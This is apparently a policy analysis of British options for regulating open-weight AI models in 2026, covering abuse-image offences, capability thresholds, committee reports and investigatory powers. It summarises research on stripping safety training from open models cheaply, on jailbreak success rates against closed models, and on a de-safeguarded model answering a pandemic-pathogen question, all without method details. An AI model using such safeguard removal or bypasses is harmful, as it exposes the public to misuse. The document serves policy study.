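The hobbyist's model can produce the same illegal images as the offender's, perhaps less convincingly. But the hobbyist may have made it to draw violent comics or legal pornography. Liability under section 72 depends on whether someone made or adapted the model to create abuse images, and the ability to create them may not be enough. A prosecutor would look for evidence of purpose in the training data, the model's file name, the images advertising it and the forum where it was posted.

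The nudification offence makes this easier to prosecute. The court considers what a reasonable person would conclude from the circumstances, so the hobbyist cannot avoid conviction just by denying the purpose. If the court decides that the model was for generating fake intimate images, the hobbyist has to prove that he or she took all reasonable steps to prevent its use without consent, which would be hard for someone who had deliberately removed every safeguard.

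A prosecutor might argue that the original developer fails the same test, because publishing weights is incompatible with taking all reasonable steps. A closed service can check each photograph that a user uploads, but an open developer cannot, and users can undo some of the safeguards it builds into the model. The developer would answer that it supplied a general tool, so it committed no offence and needs no defence. That answer should succeed for a model with many ordinary uses, but would be weaker for a model whose users mostly generate nudes. The factsheet's promise not to criminalise developers shows what ministers intended, but a court would apply the words of the Act.

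### Purpose and capability

A ban defined by purpose suits image models because an offender usually has to adapt a general model before it produces abuse images well. The law can punish that adaptation while everyone else keeps the original model. The ban needs no threshold and does not go out of date as models improve. It also applies equally to downloaded models and those offered through a service.

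A purpose-based offence works much less well for hacking. GLM-5.3 can build a complete attack without anyone adapting it for crime, and a security firm would want the same ability to test a client's network. British law already has such an offence in section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which makes it a crime to supply a program or data believing that it is likely to be used for hacking. Security professionals use many tools that criminals also use, so guidance for prosecutors asks whether the tool was developed mainly for crime and whether it is widely used for legitimate work. A general language model would easily pass that test, however well it could hack.

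A ban defined by capability would apply to such a model whatever its developer intended, and it could apply before publication. Officials would have to choose the tests, set a score, and decide how much to allow for later improvements by users. The rule would also deny the model to people with good uses for it, such as security firms. Ministers had raised almost exactly these problems in 2024, when they asked about thresholds and negative consequences.

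Both approaches have drawbacks for general image models. Under a purpose rule, police pursue altered copies one at a time, often after offenders have shared them. Under a capability rule, the government could stop the original release, but almost any good image model can produce some illegal images after retraining. A strict threshold would therefore ban most open image models, while a loose one would allow the models that offenders now retrain. For this kind of harm, the purpose rule is probably better, combined with pressure on developers to keep abuse images out of their training data.

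If one use of an unaltered model could kill many people, prosecuting the user afterwards would be a poor substitute for preventing the release, and the loss of ordinary uses might be worth accepting. Parliament's bans on image models are therefore not a template for a rule on biological or cyber capabilities.

### A power over services

The Crime and Policing Act also gives ministers a broader power, in force since April 2026, to amend the Online Safety Act 2023. They can use it to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from people using AI services to commit certain serious offences. An "AI service" is an internet service that can generate content. A host that runs Kimi K3 for paying customers would therefore be an AI service, and ministers could require it to assess risks or limit illegal content. They could extend those duties to hosts abroad with sufficient links to Britain.

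A web page that only offers the weights for download generates nothing, so it does not fit the definition. Ministers might still try to reach such pages through their wider power over illegal AI-generated content, since the Online Safety Act already covers many sites where users share files. That power concerns illegal content and particular crimes, so it would be a poor basis for restricting a model because of its ability in hacking or biology. Using it against hosts would follow the idea ministers raised in 2024 about the role of cloud companies.

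Parliament required ministers to report by 31 December 2026 on their progress towards using the power, unless they had laid draft regulations before then.

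## The 2026 argument over irreversible release

After work on the government's AI bill lapsed, MPs on the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up the question of published weights. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, chairs the committee, which has eleven members from three parties. In September 2026 it invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to give evidence. The committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists possible questions, including whether the law should require safety testing before release.

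At the hearing on 13 October, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said they had left over safety concerns. The four companies then responded, and AISI appeared last with senior officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). No panel included a Chinese developer, although Chinese companies had released the strongest open-weight models of the year.

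The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. The committee praised AISI's research but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that anyone acts when AISI and a company disagree about a model's risk. The eighth of the ten gaps it identified is "insufficient safeguards for irreversible release", and it called for stronger safeguards.

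The committee listed this gap separately from the seventh, the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment. The separation makes sense because an order to halt an open-weight model works only before publication. If a British company finished a model in March and planned to publish the weights in June, preventing a dangerous release would require AISI to have a right to test the model, the company to produce evidence of its safety, someone to have defined an unacceptable result, and a minister to have the power to block publication. The committee counted the absence of each as a gap too, and if any one of those gaps remained, the June release could go ahead.

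Ministers by convention reply within two months, which put their formal answer in January 2027.

### Four premises

The case for limiting the publication of weights can be set out as four premises:

1. Nobody can undo the publication of a model's weights.
2. Open-weight models are close enough to the frontier to be dangerous.
3. Users can remove a model's safeguards.
4. British action would change which models dangerous people can get.

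Almost nobody disputes that publication is permanent. It is less obvious how much caution this justifies. Let B be the benefit that the published model would bring each month, and m the number of months that further testing would take. Let p be the chance that the model enables a serious harm, H the cost of that harm, and q the chance that the extra tests would reveal the danger in time. Delay is worth its cost if

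p × q × H > m × B

With invented figures of £10 million a month in benefits, three months of testing, a harm H of £2 billion and a 50% chance of detecting it, delay is worthwhile if p is above 3%. H is smaller for a closed model, because the developer can withdraw it after the first attack, so the same calculation justifies less delay. H should include only the harm that the release adds. If an equally capable model can already be downloaded, H is close to zero and no delay is worthwhile. Permanence is therefore a good argument for testing the first open model to reach a dangerous level, but a weak one for testing later models that are no more capable.

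AISI estimates that open models are four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, which supports the claim that they are close to it. There is less evidence that criminals already rely on them. RUSI found that most documented criminal use of AI involved closed models. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI reported disrupting a scam network in Cambodia that had used ChatGPT. But OpenAI could report this because the scammers' requests passed through its computers. A gang that runs Kimi K3 on rented chips leaves no such record, so published cases probably understate criminal use of open models by an unknown amount.

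Official figures on attacks do not settle the argument either. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. He did not say how many involved open-weight models. Investigators were still examining a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he said AI tools had probably enabled.

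The evidence that safeguards can be removed is much firmer. RUSI cites Palisade Research, an American safety group, which removed the safety training from the smallest Llama 3 model in about five minutes for under a dollar, and from one nearly nine times as large in under an hour. Research on tamper resistance has raised the cost of removal, but it is still not high.

A fair objection is that closed models have weak safeguards too. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report*, sophisticated attackers given ten attempts get past safeguards about half the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%. Someone who has retrained an open model succeeds nearly every time. The developer of a closed model can also notice failed attempts and close the account, which the developer of an open model can't do. The difference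 is large, but smaller than it would be if closed models were safe.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls for official reviews to cover open models too. It rejects the argument that testing them is pointless because criminals will use a version with the safeguards removed. Testers can meet this objection by removing the safeguards first, as AISI does. In an example the article cites, Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an American non-profit, asked a Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and got an answer. This shows that the model no longer refuses. An expert would have to judge whether the answer was correct, and a comparison with a search engine would be needed to judge whether it added anything.

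### Would British action change the outcome?

Even if the first three premises were all true, a British limit could still be useless, because its effect would depend on who the developer was.

| Developer | Could a British law stop publication? | What a criminal in Britain could still download |
|---|---|---|
| A British company | Yes | Any foreign open-weight model |
| An American company with business in Britain | Possibly, through fines or conditions on its sales | The same file, if the company published it anyway, and any Chinese model |
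| A Chinese company with no business in Britain | No | The model itself |

Britain has some hold over the American companies. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London, and Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models. But Gemma is not the model that worries security officials. The MPs observed that most developers of the most advanced models, open and closed, are American or Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction, and they worried that cheap Chinese models could still become embedded in the British economy.

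Two days after the MPs reported, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described the same problem in a joint report. It found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, and that much of this use was hard to track. It concluded that China publishes weights as a deliberate, state-funded strategy to make other countries dependent, and that developers had begun to turn that dependence into revenue. Its recommendations fall under five headings: building an American alternative, knowing which models are in use, sharing information on threats, punishing illicit copying of American models, and setting durable rules with allies. None of the headings is a limit on publication. The United States has far more leverage over Chinese developers than the United Kingdom does, so if it puts its effort elsewhere, the UK can hardly expect to stop them from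 publishing weights on its own.

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Joe Khawam argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, and that American export controls work only at the right chokepoints, where they restrict something the other side needs. Britain's chokepoints come late in the process, when companies host models or build them into products.

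The American chairmen compared Chinese models to equipment from Huawei, which spread through rural American networks because it was cheap and worked. In 2020 British ministers told telecoms operators to strip Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. That order could work because a handful of operators own the masts and officials can check them. An order to stop using a particular model would probably work in hospitals, banks and government departments, but it would do very little about misuse, because only lawful users would obey it. Such an order is better suited to dealing with hidden faults in a model, or over-reliance on one country, than to keeping a hacking tool from criminals.

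Britain has a better chance of affecting the strongest open models through an international agreement than through a ban of its own. The United States and China both belong to the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027, and Byrne's committee has asked for evidence on a global convention on AI safety. China would have to give up open release, which, on the American account, it adopted as a strategy. But a developer that wants to start charging has its own reasons to keep its best model private, as Alibaba already does, and might not mind a treaty that made its competitors do the same. The fourth premise is false for a British ban in 2026 and uncertain for an international one.

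### Burnham's four guardrails

AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November. The next day he read two passages from their letter to the Liaison Committee, the MPs who chair the other select committees. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They thought AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but the directors stressed that they were highly uncertain.

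Both passages concern AI systems that improve themselves inside the leading laboratories, a danger that arises before anyone releases a model in any form. Burnham's reply was broader. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails on which he wants international agreement, and the table shows how each would apply to a developer that publishes weights.

| Guardrail, in brief | How a published model fits |
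|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Each user can stop their own copy; the developer cannot stop any of them |
| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | The developer can publish test results but rarely learns of an incident |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks | Easier than with a closed model, because anyone can test the file |
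| AI is a force for good, "kept out of the hands of bad actors" | The developer cannot choose who downloads the model |

Burnham put the fourth guardrail more strongly in person, telling the MPs that developers should work out how to "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors" and not make them available to bad ones. Taken literally, this means giving access only to vetted users, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, and never publishing weights.

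He probably did not mean it that literally. He did not mention open-weight models when he set out the principles, and five months earlier his party's government had offered public computing power to open-source developers. He plausibly had only the most capable models in mind, but he did not say how capable a model must be for the principle to apply. As a ministerial statement it does not limit release, but it is the closest any British prime minister has come to a principle that would require a limit.

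Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said that AISI would publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. He hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency. Byrne welcomed the principles and said they echoed his committee's report. But the MPs wanted legal powers, whereas Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent testing.

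### The fear of losing access

On 6 December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to test models independently before release. Constantin (2026) reported his reasons in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, drawing on a BBC interview and the Financial Times. Reynolds feared that Britain could lose access to frontier models if it passed such a law. He also thought that no country could pass one alone, and that having rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. Days earlier Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had called for testing before release to become the norm, which is compatible with Reynolds's position because a norm need not be a law.

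The fear is reasonable for closed models. A company that dislikes a British testing law can launch everywhere else, and British customers would then have no lawful way to use its model. Officials also worry, according to the Guardian, that a new regulator could lead to AISI losing its early access to American models. But AISI lost that access for 17 days in September, even though testing was voluntary and Britain had no such law.

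Reynolds's fear applies poorly to models that anyone can download. Moonshot cannot withhold Kimi K3 from Britain while releasing it elsewhere, because one person abroad can pass on the file. AISI would not lose testing access either, since it gets these models on release day like everyone else.

A developer can still refuse to license a model in Britain. Tencent, a Chinese company, published the weights of its HunyuanVideo model in December 2024 under a licence that excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. People in Britain could download the weights as easily as people in the United States, so the licence would have deterred careful businesses but not fraudsters. If a British law led more developers to exclude Britain, lawful users would lose access but criminals would not.

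The fear could also apply to OpenAI and Google, which publish some models and sell others as closed services. If Parliament required tests of both kinds of release, either company might hold back its closed models, which matter more to Britain's defences. A law that covered only the publication of weights would put little access at risk, but it would also do little, because the strongest open models come from developers it could not bind.

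Reynolds's better argument on open weights is therefore his other one, that there is nobody to regulate. Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. That works for closed models and for hosts that charge British customers to run an open model, but not for weights that anyone can download free from a foreign website.

### Conditions that rise with capability

In *Beyond the Binary*, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a middle course. It recommends a tiered system in which developers may release a model more or less openly depending on the evidence they have produced about its safety. They would share capable models under the right conditions and withhold a model where there was a credible threat of misuse.

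The main complaint of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, is that there is no common standard for deciding when a release is safe. Its paper *Can open weight models ever be safe* describes a release that the developer had justified under its own internal framework, without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability and presented no comparable evaluations. They may also have judged their models safe, but outsiders could not verify this. The think tank also warns supporters of openness that one major misuse of an open model could turn the public against all of them.

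In a hypothetical version of such a system, a developer could publish a model without asking permission if it scored below a set threshold on tests of hacking and biology. A model that scored higher would have to pass a full-access audit of the kind that AISI's researchers recommend. If it failed, the developer could offer it only to vetted users or through a monitored service.

This answers the worry about regulatory capture better than testing every model would. A start-up adapting a small model would pay nothing, and the cost would fall on the few developers near the threshold. It would also turn Burnham's fourth guardrail into something a company could follow. The score is still the hard part. AISI has never set one, and the government would have to keep revising it.

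The Centre for Future Generations' economic evidence is weaker than its safety argument. It cites estimates that open science is worth €65–95 billion a year to the EU economy and that open-source software adds about 2.2% to national income in the long run. It concedes that few studies measure the benefits of advanced open-weight models. Elsewhere, in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, it warns against applying open-source arguments to AI models without adjustment, because published weights raise problems that open-source software does not. The same caution applies to the economic estimates it cites.

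Legal liability could partly serve the purpose of a threshold without anyone having to set one. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) objects that large developers are too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, and argues that responsibility should lie with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. On that principle, a hospital would be responsible for using a downloaded model carelessly, but the publisher would be responsible for a model that can carry out a cyberattack as soon as it is public, because only the publisher had a chance to prevent it. However, courts act after the damage, and a judgment is useful only if the company has assets the court can reach.

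### Pursuing the users

In a proposal at RUSI, George Balston assumes that capable open-weight models will keep appearing. Balston wants the government to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to them, and to build relationships and guidance, before criminals use the models routinely. Criminals can seek out a host that runs no filters, so hosts are a natural place for the police to look.

The main statute is the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which lets police and intelligence agencies obtain communications and data about them, subject to authorisation. It covers services that help people create, manage or store communications sent over a network. That probably includes companies that answer prompts over the internet, but the Act predates them, and a company could reasonably ask whether a question put to a machine counts as a communication. Official guidance would settle that faster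 than a court case.

Many hosts are American, including Together AI and Fireworks AI, two of the five that Balston reviewed. Since October 2022 an agreement between the British and American governments has let British investigators seek data on serious crimes directly from American companies. The police might therefore learn what a suspect had asked Kimi K3, if the host had kept a record. If the host deletes prompts straight away to protect its customers' privacy, as some businesses would prefer, it will have none to hand over under a warrant. Ministers would have to decide whether to make hosts keep records, which would also affect every lawful customer.

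If a group runs the model on its own machines, officers could seize the computers, or hack them under a warrant, once they had a suspect. Clearer powers of this kind would help with fraud and extortion, where offenders act repeatedly and victims complain, but they are poorly suited to dealing with a single catastrophic attack. The British government could adopt them without the cooperation of any developer or foreign state, which is not true of any limit on release.

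### The case against any restriction

In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia organised an open letter against limits on open weights, after the Trump administration had considered them. Masnick (2026) reported on the news site Techdirt that OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, after people noticed their absence, and that Anthropic did not sign. He accused Anthropic of opposing a ban in name while favouring rules that would remove what makes open models good. Anthropic sells only closed models, and Nvidia sells chips to people running either kind, so both had a commercial reason for their position. OpenAI's and Google's signatures are harder to explain by self-interest, and they weaken the suspicion that the leading closed developers all want to eliminate open competitors.

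*AISN #78*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), covers both the Nvidia letter and a letter calling for control over the pace of AI development. A person could consistently support both letters if they wanted the strongest laboratories to slow down and everyone else to keep publishing.

NTIA, the agency that advises the US President on telecommunications, had warned two years earlier in *Policy Approaches* that limits on publishing weights could make advanced models less transparent, slow research on safety and bias, and push talent and investment towards more permissive countries. The last risk is a particular problem for Britain, which would bear it in full if it acted alone, while criminals would still have access to almost all the same models.

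A more radical objection is that open weights are the wrong target. In November, danielms (2026) argued in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* that the gravest danger is AI that improves itself until nobody can contain it. On this view, open models are not capable enough to start that process, and the smaller laboratories that use them lack the computing power. The remedy would be to stop frontier development, which does not require banning open models. The author works for a company that serves open-weight models and disclosed this at the start.

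AISI's letter gives the argument some support, since AISI's directors were also worried about self-improvement inside the leading companies. The argument does much less to answer the fear of misuse. A gang planning to attack a hospital needs a model that can hack and enough chips to run it, but the model doesn't need to be able to design its own successor.

A halt at the frontier would also make open weights matter more. If the leading companies stopped in January and open developers carried on at their existing pace, the open developers would reach January's level of hacking ability by about the summer and then publish models that had it. They might not keep up that pace. The House committee found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and if closed developers stopped releasing new models, there would be less to copy. A government that wanted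 a pause would still have only a few months to decide what to do about open developers who kept going.
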